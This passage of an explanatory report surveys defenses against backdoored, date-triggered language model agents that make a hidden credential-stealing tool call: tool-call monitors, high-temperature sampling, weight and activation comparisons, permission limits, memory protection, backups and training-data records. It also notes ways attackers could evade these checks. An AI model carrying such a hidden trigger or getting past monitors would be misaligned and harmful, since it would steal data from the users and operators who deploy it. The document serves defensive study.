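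Pallakonda and colleagues want evaluations to vary everything that a deployment might vary, including the context, the tools and the randomness of the output, and to test more intensively wherever the model's behavior begins to shift. They leave open how to build such an evaluation.

### Detecting the malicious call

A defender can monitor an agent's actions without having to guess what triggers a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier with 66 million weights first rates the call as safe, warning or critical, based on the call alone. If the rating is critical, a larger language model then uses the conversation to check whether the user's request justifies the call.

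They tried it on 10,007 shell commands, of which 3,181 were malicious:

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| Classifier, then gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.66 seconds |

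The smallest of the larger models made detection slightly worse. It approved two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged, because the user happened to be asking about credentials for the same storage service.

The perfect scores come from a narrow test, because all 3,181 malicious calls were the same command in different conversations. Encouragingly, the classifier had never seen that command in training, but a theft that resembled the agent's normal work might get through. Attackers can also adapt to a specific defense. Matsuoka cites a study of twelve defenses against jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in text, in which tailored attacks beat most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of many of those defenses had reported almost no successful attacks.

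Someone who has the weights can also look for the backdoor before deployment by raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. At a temperature of 2.0, the six poisoned models made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of prompts without the trigger. Models trained only on harmless data never made it in 12,000 trials at high temperatures. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest flagging a model if it makes the call in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials.

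This signal is far weaker than the near-certain activation a tester gets by supplying the right year, but the tester doesn't have to guess the trigger. The tester does have to recognize the malicious call, whereas Pallakonda and colleagues searched for a string they had planted. A tester who relied on the monitor would have to distinguish malicious calls, at a rate of 2% to 4%, from false alarms on up to 1.73% of legitimate calls. The false alarm rate may be higher in this test, since very random output contains odd commands of its own. Another round of training reduced the leak in the 4-billion-weight model from about 3% to 2%, so a careful attacker could make this test harder.

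### Looking for traces in the weights

Pallakonda and colleagues also compared the weights of each poisoned model with those of the original model it came from. For each block of weights, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) is the share of the fine-tuned model's weights that are at most x, and F₂(x) is the same share for the original model. The largest value for the smaller poisoned model was 0.0067, compared with 0.0030 for a model trained only on the harmless examples. For the larger models, the corresponding values were 0.0410 and 0.0280.

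These numbers mean little without a harmless model for comparison, because all fine-tuning changes the weights. The harmless model with 8 billion weights moved further from its original than the poisoned one with 4 billion. An auditor therefore needs the training recipe to produce a harmless model, and a dishonest publisher can misstate that recipe. Nobody has tested how accurate the recipe has to be.

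Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared models' internal activity instead. The 360-million-weight test model wrote database code with a security flaw when its input gave the year as 2024, and generally wrote safer code when the year was 2023. Kumar subtracted the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's on the same inputs, then used a *sparse autoencoder* to split the difference into thousands of features. One feature was active only on inputs with the trigger.

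That feature picked out only a quarter of the triggered inputs, the maximum possible under the scoring method. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of 2,500 inputs, or 125, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. The larger limitation is that Kumar chose the best feature using labels that showed which inputs had the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to find the feature some other way, and would also need the original model.

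A Microsoft scanner comes closer to solving that problem, because it tries to reconstruct the trigger from poisoned training examples that the model has memorized. According to Matsuoka, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The scanner works mainly on fixed phrases, and the largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

Standard safety benchmarks didn't help detect the poisoned models. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of the one trained on harmless data. On XSTest, which includes safe prompts that models tend to refuse, the poisoned models scored higher. These benchmarks measure average behavior without the trigger, and a well-made backdoor leaves that behavior almost unchanged.

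### Limiting what a triggered agent can do

Matsuoka prefers controls that don't rely on detection succeeding. The most important is a program outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call. It applies fixed rules about the operation, the destination and the amount of data, so an agent's arguments can't change the result.

The same agent shouldn't be able to both read secrets and send data to any destination. SilentCall's command needed both abilities, so a rule that allowed uploads only to the company's own storage would have stopped it regardless of the date. For destructive backdoors, Matsuoka recommends read-only access by default, a ban on bulk deletion and outside approval for irreversible changes.

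These limits make agents less useful. One such system, CaMeL, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test of tool-using agents while maintaining its security guarantee. The limits also fail if an agent finds a route the rules don't cover, or if the harmful action looks just like a permitted one. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit code can still insert a subtle flaw.

A hidden rule can be stored outside the model's weights, in an agent's long-term memory, its startup instructions or an add-on. Replacing the model would not remove it, so these places need separate protection. Matsuoka recommends recording where each memory came from, preventing outside text from changing an agent's instructions, and checking permission again when a memory leads to an important action.

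Hiding the date may work less well against a rule written in plain words than against one stored in the model's weights, because an agent that reads the rule might look up the date. But people can also read a written rule, which they can't do with a rule in the weights.

Hiding the date blocks only one possible broadcast, and blocking a broadcast isn't enough by itself because agents can also pass the attack to each other. According to Matsuoka's analysis, an operator who can't stop the attack at a step that every route shares has to block the spread between agents. The operator also has to either block the broadcast, or verify every released model and add-on and control what gets written to agents' stored state.

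Matsuoka uses invented numbers to show how easily such spread can go unnoticed. Suppose each compromised agent that can write to shared memory compromises, on average, *a* = 0.75 others of its own kind and *b* = 0.40 more isolated agents before people remove it. Each compromised isolated agent compromises *c* = 0.55 of the networked kind and *d* = 0.45 of its own. Within either group, the attack would die out, because *a* and *d* are below 1. Across both groups, it grows if

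b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

The left side is 0.22 and the right side is about 0.14, so the attack grows by about 9% per round. Isolating messages, quarantining imported files and removing compromised agents faster might cut the four numbers to 0.35, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The left side would then be 0.008 and the right side 0.572, and the attack would fade quickly.

Matsuoka describes another experiment, in which a malicious message spread through an agent program called OpenClaw. Running the agents in a *sandbox*, a sealed environment that can't change the host computer's settings, reduced complete infections to zero. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. Yet none of the 82 public configurations the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on.

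Recovery controls matter most if all other defenses fail at once. Matsuoka recommends backups that ordinary agents have no credentials to alter, with at least one copy offline or under separate administration. After an attack, the company should first revoke the agents' credentials and cut their outside connections. It should then rebuild memories, add-ons and settings from trusted records, because restoring them wholesale could bring back the hidden rule. These steps can reverse a mass deletion but not a data theft.

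### Keeping a record of the training data

A company that trains its own models has its earliest chance to stop a backdoor before the poisoned data reaches the model. To do so, it needs a record of everything used in training and where it came from, which no single employee can alter.

Large amounts of clean data offer little protection. In Pallakonda and colleagues' training runs, adding harmless examples didn't raise the minimum number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor. No model acquired it with fewer than 750, and most attempts needed more. In a separate study that Matsuoka describes, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish on command, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

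Training error, the usual measure of training progress, also doesn't indicate how reliably a backdoor works. In four runs that differed only in their random starting point, the final training error was almost identical, but the backdoor fired on anywhere from 23% to 99.7% of triggered requests.

A complete record would let the company search for suspicious patterns before training. SilentCall's poisoned examples all gave the same year and contained the same upload command, so sorting the conversations by stated year and comparing their tool calls would have exposed them. A subtler attacker could vary the examples or make each one look harmless, but the record would still help auditors choose which years and other conditions to test. If a backdoor were found later, investigators could use the record to trace its source and find every other model trained on the same data.

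The company must also make sure that the model it deploys is the one trained on the recorded data, since an attacker with enough access could swap the weights. Users who download a model depend on the publisher's honesty, and may also depend on strangers, because other people often release compressed versions of popular models. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that anyone who compresses a model this way has the same opportunity to add a backdoor as the original publisher.

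### Comparing the defenses

In the table, "any" means that the measure doesn't depend on what triggers the backdoor.

| Defense | What it needs | Triggers it covers | Main costs and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding or freezing the date | Control of every source of the date | Stated dates, including those combined with another condition | Less useful for date-dependent work; the model may find the date elsewhere |
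| Randomizing the date | The same control, for each instance | Staggers threshold triggers but doesn't stop them | Wrong dates for users; some are harmed before the warning |
| Testing under many dates | Control of the date and a way to check tool calls | Dates alone, within the range tested | About 20,000 runs for 20 years; misses second conditions and models that recognize the test |
| Monitoring tool calls | The agent's tool calls | Any | About half a second per call and 1.73% false alarms; proven on one malicious command |
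| High-temperature sampling | The weights and a way to recognize a malicious call | Potentially any; tested on one year | Thousands of runs; weak signal that attackers can reduce |
| Comparing weights | The original model, the training recipe and clean data | Potentially any; tested on one year | Training a second model; a false recipe may defeat it |
| Comparing internal activity | The original model and both models' internals | Tested on one year in a small model | Finding the relevant feature without knowing the trigger |
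| Standard safety benchmarks | Access to the model | None reliably | False reassurance |
| Limiting permissions | A program outside the model that checks every action | Any | Fewer completed tasks; permitted actions can still do harm |
| Protecting stored state and isolating agents | Control of memory, add-ons and messages | Rules stored outside the weights, and spread between agents | Less sharing between agents; doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights |
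| Protected backups | Storage that agents can't alter | Any, for destructive attacks | Storage and recovery time; no help against theft |
| Tracking training data | A complete, tamper-proof record from the developer | Any that came in through recorded data | Large engineering effort; misses disguised data and swapped weights |
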